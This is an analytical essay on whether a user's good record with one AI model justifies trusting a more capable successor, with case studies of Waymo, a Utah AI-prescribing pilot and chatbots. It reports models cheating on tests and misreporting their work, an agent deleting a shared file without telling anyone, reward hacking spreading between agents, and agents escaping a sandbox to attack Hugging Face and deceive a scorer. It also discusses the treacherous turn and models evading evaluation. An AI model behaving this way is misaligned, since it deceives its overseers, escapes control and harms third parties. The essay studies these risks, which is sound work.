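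Accenture, a consultancy, asked consumers more directly about such a step. According to Chain Store Age, 31% said they would feel more comfortable moving to autonomous agents after one had handled a low-risk order well, such as restocking household staples, if they had safeguards such as an instant override. This fits both the idea that people learn from success and the finding that having control makes systems acceptable to people. But respondents were predicting their own feelings, which people often get wrong.

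Answers about trust and acceptance can differ widely, even within the same survey. Of more than 25,000 consumers in 16 countries, 74% said they would sooner trust an AI agent than their best friend to buy something for them, according to TechRadar's *Are we finally starting to trust agents?*. Only 9% would let an agent complete purchases on its own. Some people may trust an agent and still want the final say, while others may just have little confidence in their best friend's choices.

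People also use agents that they don't fully trust. Bacudo (2026), in *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk*, describes a survey of 2,026 American adults by SEON, which sells fraud prevention and so has an interest in the subject. Of the respondents, 68% used an AI agent for a personal task at least once a week, but 50% were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card, even for a purchase they had requested.

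Conjointly found that only 32% of Americans would consider using an agent, which is hard to reconcile with the 68% who use one every week. The most likely explanation is that the two groups understood "agent" differently. Someone who asks a chatbot to compare hotels may count that as using an agent in one survey, but in another may picture an agent as software that books the room and pays for it.

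Estimates of actual use in Australia vary for similar reasons. Telsyte's *Four in five AI users now engage monthly* reports that 27% of Australian AI users have had AI complete tasks for them, counting product comparisons as tasks. EY found that 14% of Australians had used AI that acted for them without human intervention in the previous six months, and that 10% let AI automatically refill shopping carts and make purchases. In Conjointly's survey, only 7% would let an agent make a purchase without approval. The samples and questions differ, but some people may already let AI act for them by default in ways they would refuse if asked.

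### Does use raise trust, or do trusting people use AI more?

Even a survey that measured both use and trust perfectly could not show which one caused the other. Suppose half of people trust AI, half are wary of it, and nothing changes their minds. If 80% of the trusting people and 20% of the wary people use AI, then 80% of users will trust it but only 20% of non-users will. Use has had no effect on anyone's trust in this example, but the gap looks like strong evidence that use builds trust.

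Trends can mislead in the opposite direction. If employers and phone makers then push AI on everyone, and the share of wary people who use it rises from 20% to 60%, the share of users who trust it will fall from 80% to 57%, even though still nobody has changed their mind. Use would seem to reduce trust.

Something like this may be happening in the United States. In surveys by the Pew Research Center (2026), the share of American adults who said they interact with AI at least several times a day rose from 22% in February 2024 to 36% in February 2026. Yet in the latest survey 40% expected AI to make society worse and 59% distrusted companies to manage it responsibly, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Growing use can coexist with widespread distrust, but those opinions are about AI's effects on society and about the companies, and someone might hold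 them while trusting her own chatbot to summarise a report.

Panel data, which come from asking the same people repeatedly, would help show whether using AI increases trust. If people who start using AI become more trusting afterwards than similar people who don't, use probably plays a part. If they were more trusting before they started, selection explains at least some of the difference. According to its account of its methods, the Pew Research Center recruits respondents from a standing panel, but the national totals don't show how any individual's views changed.

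Two smaller studies that followed individuals suggest that use and trust can affect each other. Students' trust in a coding assistant changed as they used it, rising for some and falling for others. In Fang and colleagues' four-week trial, people who trusted the chatbot more at the start tended to become more dependent on it. Neither study replaced the model partway through with a more capable one.

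Changes to a new model after its release also make it hard to study how people respond to a replacement. Naito limited his study to 48 hours because OpenAI kept adjusting GPT-5 without public documentation, and he argues that outsiders could not have distinguished a change in users' attitudes from a change in the model. The vendor can do this more easily because it can record which version each customer used and when. It could also give the new model to a random group of customers a month before the rest and compare which tasks each group was willing to delegate.

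## Whether a good record justifies trusting a more capable system

Suppose the bookkeeper lets the new model prepare a tax return because the old one matched payments well for a year. She is drawing a conclusion about one system from the record of another, and the conclusion needs four premises:

1. The earlier system behaved well.
2. Someone would have noticed if it had misbehaved.
3. The successor shares whatever made the earlier system behave well.
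4. The successor's tasks, powers and incentives resemble those behind the record.

A customer who takes a second car to the garage that repaired her first one reasons in the same way. Her inference is fairly safe because the mechanics who repaired the first car will also work on the second, and they have the same reasons to do the job properly. An AI vendor, however, may have trained the new model differently from the old one, and may give it access to the firm's bank account as well as its invoices.

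### How much a clean record proves

The first premise is a claim about a failure rate. If a system fails in a share *p* of sessions, and one session's outcome doesn't affect another's, the probability of *n* sessions without a failure is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

To get a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, statisticians find the *p* that makes this probability 5%. That value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the rule of three. After 750 clean sessions, the upper bound is about 3/750, or 0.4%. If the true rate were higher, the bookkeeper would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

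A failure rate of 0.4% is one failure in 250 sessions, so her record is compatible with about three failures in the next 750. Whether that is good enough depends on what a failure costs. At that rate, a $1,000 mistake costs $4 per session on average, but a $1 million mistake costs $4,000. To show that the larger mistake costs at most $4 per session on average, she would need to bound the rate at one in 250,000, which takes 750,000 clean sessions.

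The bound also applies only to the same system on similar tasks. If the vendor replaced the model after session 700, the new model has a record of 50 sessions, which gives a bound of about 6%. If only 100 of the 750 sessions involved foreign payments, the bound for those is 3%.

If 1,000 users have 750 clean sessions each, they have 750,000 between them, more than any individual will ever complete. Their pooled records can rule out failure rates far too low for any one of them to detect. But the pooled figure is an average across all tasks. If one user in 1,000 runs payroll through the assistant, the pool contains only 750 payroll sessions, and the bound for payroll is back at 0.4%. Copies of the same model also share the same weaknesses, so a change in tax law could make all of them fail on the same day. The rule of three doesn't account for that, because it only holds when sessions are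 independent.

A pool also needs a count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* publishes 3,607 users' reports of misbehaving AI agents, gathered from public posts. An AI classifier labelled 17% of them as involving destructive actions and rated 3.4% as severe, meaning the harm was irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the reports, and nobody knows how many sessions they came from. If users had reported every incident, the failure rate would be 0.036% over 10 million sessions and a thousand times lower over 10 billion. The collection can't show how often agents fail, but the bookkeeper can learn from it about kinds of failure she has never seen. Vendors are better able to calculate rates because they know how many sessions they have run.

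### Failures that nobody noticed

If the bookkeeper notices only a share *c* of the failures, the bound becomes 3/(*c* × *n*). At the 13.6% detection rate of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, 750 sessions in which the bookkeeper noticed no failures would lower the upper bound on the failure rate to only about 2.9%.

Even that calculation is valid only if the failures she misses are a random sample. Some failures look like successes, so she is more likely to miss them. If the month's accounts don't balance, for example, an assistant could invent an entry for the difference, and she would see balanced accounts and count the session in its favour.

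AI models already do similar things in tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks with clear rules, and all five tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at 14.1%. When the testers asked the models afterwards whether they had cheated, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI doesn't assume that the models meant to deceive anyone, but it warns that more capable models could find unforeseen ways to cheat or try harder to hide it.

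How much cheating people find also depends on how closely they look. One earlier audit of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, found cheating in 0.3% of logs, and another found it in 3.4% of successful runs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 of these tasks under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 runs. When the instructions didn't mention cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% legitimately, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Since the audits covered different runs, closer reading may not explain the whole difference.

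The strictest instructions not to cheat reduced the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and in four models the instructions increased the tendency. The method also shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the computers that ran the test. A supervisor who had learned to check the search history would therefore have caught a smaller share of the cheating than before.

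The auditors did find the cheating, so a defender of the proposal can argue that the second premise can hold if someone reads the logs carefully enough. But cheating may become harder to detect with stronger models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Those accounts come from unnamed sources and don't show how often this happens.

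How much a clean year should reassure the bookkeeper depends on how likely a year of use is to expose an untrustworthy assistant. Suppose one system in ten is untrustworthy. If a year of use would expose such a system 90% of the time, a clean year lowers the chance that her assistant is untrustworthy from 10% to about 1%. If a year would expose it only 20% of the time, the chance falls to about 8%. If such a system never misbehaves in a way that anyone can see, the chance stays at 10%.

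### What the old and new models have in common

Two models with the same brand name can behave very differently. The security company Gray Swan uses 25 scenarios to test how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and it posts the results in a public tracker. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

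The figures below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and from Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

| Developer | Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
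| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, which shows that experience with one Gemini model is a poor guide to another. Even the two Gemini 4 models in the table differ by more than a factor of two, while OpenAI's two models cheated at almost the same rate. The gap between 3.8 Flash and 4 Neon doesn't measure how much Google improved from one generation to the next, because the models also differ in tier. Google uses the name Flash for its faster, cheaper models.

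The two Claude Opus models make a better comparison because they belong to the same tier. Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, although the margin of error is wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5). This supports OpenAI's argument that developers learn from one system how to make the next one safer. But the old model's record would have been a poor guide to the new one, because a user who had watched Opus 5 cheat would have expected Opus 5.5 to do the same.

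A model may also behave well only because it isn't capable of misbehaving, in which case a more capable one may behave worse. A model that can't find the file containing the answers won't cheat by reading it, so a year of honest results from that model may reflect its weakness more than its training. According to Mills, models that learn by reinforcement get better at gaming their rewards as they become more capable. In the Opus comparison, improvements in training seem to have outweighed any such effect, at least for the kinds of cheating that Gray Swan looks for. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

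A bad record may be stronger evidence of how an AI system will behave on other tasks than a good one. Faisal describes research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. A user who catches her assistant inventing an entry to balance the accounts therefore has reason to worry about its behaviour on other tasks too. Months of honest bookkeeping are weaker evidence that it will be honest on tasks where it could gain more by cheating.

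### From working alone to working in groups

The proposal has people learn about AI one to one, but the systems they use later may work mostly with other AI systems. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on how much this matters, using six leading models and 20,111 agents. Reward hacking here means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat then cheated too.

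Rejecting the cheat gave little protection, as 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned it down. The effect also carried over to a different problem with no record of teammates' attempts, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

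The experiments gave agents some encouragement to cheat. A third of them cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate to copy, when they knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. But many workplaces also reward whatever passes the check. If the bookkeeper's new assistant shares a log with other agents, they may still imitate a false entry that she finds and rejects. Her year alone with the old assistant would not have shown her this.

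A real incident in July 2026 was similar in some ways. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke out of their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

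One answer is to observe the system in a wider range of situations before giving it more powers. The vendor could test the new model in groups, and the bookkeeper could let it prepare bank transfers for a month before letting it send any. This addresses differences in tasks and powers. Differences in incentives are harder to address, because a system might behave well in every early stage in order to reach a later one where it has more to gain.

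### Good behaviour as a strategy

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI system with aims its developers would reject has a reason to cooperate while it is weak, since they could otherwise correct it or switch it off. It no longer has that reason once it is too strong for them to stop. Bostrom called this change a treacherous turn. Before the turn, systems with good aims and systems with bad ones behave alike, so observers can't tell them apart by watching them.

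Bostrom also imagined how the public might come to trust such a system. In his scenario, people use cars, robots and other machines run by weak AI, some of which have accidents. Smarter versions have fewer, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. This is true of the systems they have seen, but believing it leaves them unprepared for one that is clever enough to behave safely until they can no longer stop it.

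Economists have studied a similar problem between people. In Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, two partners who are unsure of each other choose how much to put at stake over time, and each decides whether to cooperate or betray. A simplified version with one possible betrayer shows why the pace matters. Suppose an untrustworthy agent can betray its user once. Doing so at stage *t* gains it an amount *s_t* and ends the relationship. It values a gain one stage later at a fraction *δ* of the same gain now. It will therefore wait for the next stage if

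*δ* × *s_(t+1)* > *s_t*.

When *δ* is 0.9, the agent waits to betray if the stakes grow by more than about 11% per stage. The table compares two growth rates for stakes that start at $100. "Value now" is what a future betrayal is worth to the agent at the first stage.

| Stage | Stakes, doubling | Value now | Stakes, growing 5% | Value now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
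| 2 | $200 | $180 | $105 | $95 |
| 5 | $1,600 | $1,050 | $122 | $80 |
| 10 | $51,200 | $19,836 | $155 | $60 |

If the stakes double at each of ten stages, an untrustworthy agent behaves perfectly for nine stages and betrays its user at the tenth. The user learns nothing from the nine good stages, because a trustworthy agent would have behaved the same way. If one agent in ten was untrustworthy at the start, one in ten still is. If the stakes instead grow by 5% at each stage, an untrustworthy agent betrays its user at the first stage, for $100, so any agent that gets through that stage is trustworthy.

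Raising the stakes cautiously takes time, however. Going from $100 to $51,200 takes nine doublings but 66 increases of 10%, a rate just slow enough to make an untrustworthy agent reveal itself. If each increase takes a month, AI capabilities are growing faster than that. The task length that METR measures doubles every 3.6 months, which is growth of about 21% a month. If what people entrusted to AI grew at the same rate, an agent that discounted the future by 10% a month would wait for higher stakes before betraying their trust.

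Starting small can work when the partners control the pace. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, a later version of Watson's model, partners generally do best by starting small and raising the stakes over time, and it quickly becomes clear which partners are good and which are bad. Two good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are about each other at first. The bookkeeper has less control, because her vendor decides when to release a new model and her competitors may push her to give it more work.

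Starting at high stakes would also expose an untrustworthy agent, but the losses would be large. According to *Gradualism in a principal agent interaction*, when the first stakes are high enough relative to the later ones, an agent has no reason to protect its reputation and takes what it can get immediately.

Early stages are much better at revealing ability. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) models buyers who place a small trial order with a supplier in a developing country to find out whether it could carry out a large project. A supplier that can't do the work can't hide that by waiting for the larger project. Similarly, a year of correctly matched payments is good evidence that an assistant can match payments, even if it provides little evidence of what the assistant would do with access to the bank account.

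Applying the model to AI requires strong assumptions. The agent has to keep the same aims across many sessions, foresee that the stakes will rise, and care about what happens then. It also has to last long enough to benefit. If the vendor has a 50% chance of replacing it before each new stage, the agent values a gain at the next stage at 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, times the same gain now. Even if the stakes double at each stage, waiting is then worth only 90% as much as betraying at once. Frequent replacement would therefore expose bad behaviour earlier, unless the agent values its successor's gains as much as its own.

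In late 2026, developers and outside testers reported that some models reasoned about how their behaviour in training would shape them or later models. This reasoning makes it harder to assume that AI systems consider only their current task, though it doesn't prove that a model is waiting for a chance to behave differently.

### Testing and looking inside

Testers can tempt an agent with high stakes without taking a real risk. They might give the bookkeeper's assistant what looks like unrestricted access to a client's bank account but is actually a fake account. If 99 out of 100 such temptations are tests and the agent can't tell which, an agent that takes the first one has a 99% chance of being caught without doing any harm. An agent that understands the odds may behave well for longer, but only by also passing up real opportunities to misbehave. Either result is better for the user than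 a record from small jobs alone.

The weak point is that the agent may recognise the tests. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers independent outside testing and the possibility that a model detects that it is being evaluated or deliberately underperforms. Outside testers help because the developer has an interest in a good result, but they can't easily make a fake bank look real to a model with more banking knowledge than they have.

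Researchers can also study what happens inside a model. They can look for a pattern of internal activity that appears when the model treats a situation as a test, suppress it, and see whether the model behaves worse. They can also train a detector, often called a probe, on internal activity from cases in which the model was known to be deceptive or honest, and then use it on new cases.

Evidence of this kind could separate two systems that behave identically. In the earlier example, one agent in ten is untrustworthy but patient enough to behave well for nine stages, so nine good stages leave the odds unchanged. Suppose a probe flags 80% of untrustworthy agents and wrongly flags 5% of trustworthy ones. The chance that the bookkeeper's agent is untrustworthy then falls from 10% to 2.3% if the probe doesn't flag it, and rises to 64% if it does.

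Those error rates are invented, and real ones are hard to measure because researchers need examples of untrustworthy agents. They can train a small model to misbehave, but a capable model that learned to misbehave by itself may work differently inside. A probe that worked on the old model may also fail on the new one, so relying on its record requires the same third premise as relying on the assistant's. A developer would have to validate the probe again for each successor.

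### The dispute over gradual release

OpenAI's argument for releasing systems in steps depends on people having time to learn from each step. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied in 2023 that a company serious about this would release one system and wait to release another until society had fully adapted and researchers had learned everything they could from the first. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and was about to announce GPT-4. In Alexander's view, OpenAI was gradual only compared with a company that did its research in secret and released everything at once.

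How long to wait depends on what people need to learn. A million users can produce 750,000 sessions in a day, enough to reveal most common faults. But no number of users can show in a day how three years of using an assistant affects a bookkeeper's skills, or how tax inspectors will treat the assistant's mistakes.

Alexander considers several reasons for moving fast anyway. A company that cares about safety might need to stay ahead of those that don't, so that it can slow down later, when stronger models are available to study. An early accident might also alarm people while there is still time to act. He is sceptical, partly because rivals kept catching up with whichever company led, and partly because the safety researchers he spoke to already had more than enough to study. The argument about accidents also fits badly with gradual trust-building, because it relies on early failures making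 people more wary, when early use is meant to make them more willing to go further.

Other critics think gradual release can't prevent sudden changes in the technology itself. If a model becomes able to escape its developers' control, they won't get a second attempt at controlling it, whatever their experience with weaker models. These critics want developers to learn more from existing models, including by studying their internals, before building stronger ones.

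*On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* takes a position between the two. It accepts step-by-step release for present systems, with precautions, but argues that capabilities have already jumped several times, possibly with GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1. Another jump could make existing safety methods stop working just as failures become more dangerous. On this view, releases are useful partly for working out when to stop, and a company can release more boldly to a small group of users because it has better options if something goes wrong.

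By November 2026 the disagreement had reached the staff of Anthropic and OpenAI. More than two dozen sources told Mills that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. One researcher argued that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", which is close to Bostrom's argument. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back.

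The companies were also debating whether to keep their most advanced models for internal use. Doing so would protect the public from some failures, but Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the attack on Hugging Face came from unreleased models. Keeping models internal would also mean that the public had experience only with weaker systems. If a company later released a model several generations ahead, the bookkeeper's record with her old assistant would be even less relevant, and she would have to rely on what the company and outside testers had published about the models in between.

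## Staged deployment in practice

In staged deployment, a company extends a system's users, tasks or autonomy in steps, and each step depends on the results of the one before. From outside, this can look the same as releasing products one after another. A company that launches a new chatbot every four months is moving gradually, but its deployment is staged only if the results of one launch could change its decision to go ahead with the next.

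Four features mark the difference:

1. The first step is small, so an early failure harms few people.
2. The company or a regulator decides beforehand what result would justify the next step.
3. The evidence covers all users, including those for whom nothing went wrong.
4. The company can go back if the results are bad.

Choosing the measure beforehand matters because a company that chooses it afterwards can usually find a reason to proceed. Suppose it tracks ten independent measures of quality, and a worthless update has a 5% chance of appearing to improve each one. There is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear to improve.

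### Waymo's route into a new city

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opens each new city in roughly the same order. Its cars first drive themselves with a human specialist at the wheel, then with no one there and only employees as passengers. Next, Waymo invites members of the public from a waiting list. Finally, anyone can order a ride.

In Denver, the first three steps took about a year. Waymo announced in *From the road* (2025) that its cars would arrive that autumn. In July 2026 it said it would soon take the specialists out of its cars there and in San Diego, Tampa and Las Vegas. Waymo reported in *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) that the first public passengers in those three cities followed in September, from waiting lists of tens of thousands in each city. Las Vegas was not included. Differences in results could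 explain why the cities moved at different speeds, but so could permits and business plans.

In Dallas, which was further along, Waymo sent its first invitations in February 2026, according to its blog post *Ready to Ride* (2026). It opened the service to everyone in August, after nearly 150,000 people from the waiting list had taken rides. Waymo stages freeway driving separately, and it planned to test freeway driving in Dallas without a human driver before offering it to passengers.

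In California, Waymo needs the state's permission to move to the next stage of deployment. A Waymo filing cites the Department of Motor Vehicles' November 2025 approval of a wider operating area. Aere (2026) reports in *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* that the company received its final approval for San Diego in August 2026.

Waymo also returns to an earlier step when it introduces a new type of car. When it began using the Hyundai Ioniq 5, it put specialists in those cars, even though its other types of car were already driving without them. By contrast, when a vendor replaces the model behind an AI assistant, the new model may keep every permission the user gave the old one.

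Waymo evaluates new software against the twelve criteria in Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues' *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025) before releasing it. For one criterion, Waymo simulates emergencies caused by other road users and compares the software with a benchmark, such as a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver. Other criteria cover predicted crash rates, traffic law, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and improper stops. Waymo sets targets before each evaluation. A safety board then decides whether to release the software, how many miles it may drive and in which cities. Single events have blocked releases. After a release, Waymo monitors the cars and can suspend part or all of the service.

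On this account, Waymo has all four features, but outsiders can't fully check the second. Favarò and colleagues, who work for Waymo, don't publish the targets, and everyone who sets and applies them works there. The company also combines the twelve results by judgement rather than a fixed formula. Outsiders therefore can't tell how demanding the targets are, or whether Waymo has ever gone ahead after missing one.

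### The crash record

Outsiders can check much more of what happens after release. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles there with no human driver. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
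|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo has to report its crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, and it publishes its mileage and a list of cases so that others can repeat the calculation. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which is peer-reviewed, covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 and also found significantly fewer crashes. The largest reduction was in injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, which were 96% less frequent (with a margin of 87% to 99%).

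*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses federal reports from all companies with driverless cars. It has no mileage figures, so it can't show crash rates, but the mix of crash types is consistent with Waymo's comparison.

People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, Waymo's advantage would still be about 74%, rather than 82%. The choice of human drivers matters more, because the comparison includes people who were drunk or looking at their phones, and a careful driver would have a lower crash rate than the one in the table.

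The figures also exclude freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Waymo began carrying public passengers in Denver, which does, in September, before the service had operated through a winter there. Its newer system draws on winter driving in places such as Michigan and the Sierra Nevada, but the crash comparison contains no evidence of how well that preparation worked.

Deaths are too rare for a useful comparison. Even if Waymo's cars had driven all 271.3 million miles without a death, the 3/*n* bound from the previous section would be about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the overall rate on American roads.

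Crash rates can also miss dangerous behaviour. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 cars after low-speed collisions with gates and chains. That December it announced another recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Crash rates don't count a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone. In Austin, the school district found such violations using cameras on its buses, and it reported further violations after Waymo had changed the software to prevent them. Waymo could update its whole fleet at once, but it needed evidence from people who weren't its customers to learn that its first fix for the school bus problem had not worked.

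### Passengers and everybody else

A passenger can learn almost nothing about these crash rates from her own trips. If she takes 100 rides of five miles each, her chance of avoiding an injury crash is 99.97% at Waymo's rate and 99.8% at the human rate, so her rides would probably be uneventful either way. She does learn whether the car brakes smoothly and whether she feels at ease in it.

People who have tried a driverless car seem to feel more at ease with them. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*), 40% of those who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be very or extremely comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of those who had not. Among all adults, 71% said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable.

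As with the surveys of AI use, selection could explain the whole difference. It would do so if people who already felt comfortable were about nine times as likely as others to have taken a ride. That is a large ratio, but the people who have ridden so far are unusual. In *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*, Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 adults in early 2026 and found that 12.8% of those aged 25 to 44 had ridden in a driverless car, compared with 1.1% of those aged 65 or over. People with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely to have ridden in one as people with some college education or an associate degree.

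Researchers could use Waymo's waiting lists to separate the effect of riding from the effect of who chooses to ride, because everyone on a list has asked for access. If Waymo invited some of them at random, then a month later researchers could survey both the people invited and those still waiting. Any large difference in comfort would probably come from the rides.

Most people encounter Waymo's cars only from outside, if at all. Only 22% of Batur and Pendyala's respondents would feel comfortable walking or cycling near a driverless car. The proposal to build trust through personal use offers little to a cyclist who never orders a ride but is exposed to the same software. For her, the relevant evidence is that Waymo's cars had 86% fewer crashes that injured cyclists than human drivers would have had.

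Unlike drivers of partly automated cars, passengers in a driverless taxi don't have to supervise it, so their safety doesn't depend on their attention. Still, 74% of respondents in the same survey wanted to be able to take over manually if something went wrong, and an equal share wanted communities to have a say in how transport uses AI.

YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that Americans' impressions of Waymo worsened in 2026 while their willingness to consider using it rose. These trends could come from different people. Someone in Denver can now consider a ride that she couldn't have ordered a year earlier, while someone in a city without the service may know about it only from news of recalls. The same person might also think less of Waymo than before but still order a ride because it is cheap or nearby. Either way, rising demand is evidence of acceptance, and a company that took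 it as evidence of trust could misread its customers.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah let an AI system from Nolla Health begin issuing new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review. The table adds the 3/*n* bound on the error rate, assuming the physician finds no errors.

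| Patients | What the physician does | Upper bound if no errors appear |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | 3% |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the decisions afterwards | 0.6% |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

These bounds assume that a physician would notice every error, but even the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment missed many. If Nolla's reviewers caught half the errors, the bounds would double to 6% and 1.2%. The company could get better evidence by having the physician choose a treatment for some patients before seeing the AI's choice.

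Reviewing a prescription also doesn't show whether the treatment worked. Acne treatments often take weeks to have a visible effect, so if patients sign up quickly, the system could pass the first stage before anyone knows how the first patients responded. And if a treatment harmed one patient in 10,000, there would be a 95% chance that none of the first 500 were harmed. The restriction to skin treatments protects against rare errors better than the review does, because it limits how much harm an error can cause.

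The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement* (2026) with Nolla gives the company relief from certain state rules only for the service in its proposal, which includes a safety protocol. Patient numbers alone would be a weak condition for moving to the next stage, since 100 reviews could turn up no errors or 20 errors. To meet the second feature of staged deployment, a protocol would also have to state how many errors, and of what severity, would stop the pilot from advancing.

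The agreement lasts 12 months unless the parties extend it. This is a strong form of the power to go back, because the relief ends by default. Patients can still seek a legal remedy for physical harm under any law the agreement doesn't waive.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which another company's AI renews existing prescriptions, used a different rule. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician had to verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system could renew that class by itself. A good record with blood-pressure drugs therefore can't qualify the system to renew antidepressants. If the physician finds no errors in the 250 renewals, the upper bound on the error rate for that class is 1.2%. Reviewers then check about 10% of renewals at random. The bookkeeper could apply the same rule by checking a fixed number each of domestic payments,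 foreign payments and tax entries before she lets her assistant handle that type alone.

### Chatbots and agents

General-purpose chatbots have weaker versions of some of these features. OpenAI first tried its April 2025 update to GPT-4o with expert testers and a small group of users. The model also had to pass tests, but none of them measured sycophancy, and the evidence from users included approval ratings, which flattery can raise. The ability to roll back the update worked best. OpenAI began restoring the old version four days after the release and finished in about a day.

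A company can do this only while it runs the model on its own computers. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, other people can keep using their copies after it withdraws the original.

AI developers publish some conditions for release, mostly about severe harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, requires safeguards before release once a model reaches certain levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons. Unlike Waymo's targets, these thresholds are public, but OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The requirements could therefore change for reasons unrelated to the model's results.

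A threshold for biological weapons also doesn't help the bookkeeper, who needs to know how often the new model will match a payment to the wrong invoice. Waymo can divide its injury crashes by its miles because both are fairly easy to count. Chatbots do thousands of kinds of work, with no agreed unit like the mile or standard failure like the crash. Users also miss many failures, whereas Waymo's cars have sensors that record collisions.

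Customers who use agents can skip steps on their own. A bookkeeper using an agent can turn off approvals whenever she likes, whereas a Waymo passenger can't put the company's untested software on the freeway. When Anthropic made automated checks the default in Claude Code, it did roll out the change in stages, and it published a comparison of the checks with human reviewers. Such a comparison can show that a new arrangement works better, but a company can show that a bad result would have stopped the change only if it announces its target before running the test.

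Chatbots also resemble Waymo in that people can use them more while thinking less of them. The *AI Trust Report 2026* from the polling company Morning Consult (Laughlin, 2026) found that trust in AI was declining even as usage rose. AI was the tenth most distrusted of 198 business categories.

### Where the trust comes from

The table compares the three cases by the four features.

| Feature | Waymo | Utah acne pilot | Chatbots and agents |
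|---|---|---|---|
| Limited first step | Employees, then invited passengers | 100 patients and a short list of treatments | Often a small test group |
| Measure of success fixed in advance | Targets exist but are not public | Patient numbers set the stages | Mostly for severe harms |
| Evidence from all users | All injury crashes, with mileage | First 500 patients, then a sample | Usage records, but many failures go unnoticed |
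| Power to go back | Can restrict or suspend service | Relief ends after 12 months by default | Can withdraw a hosted model, but not published weights |

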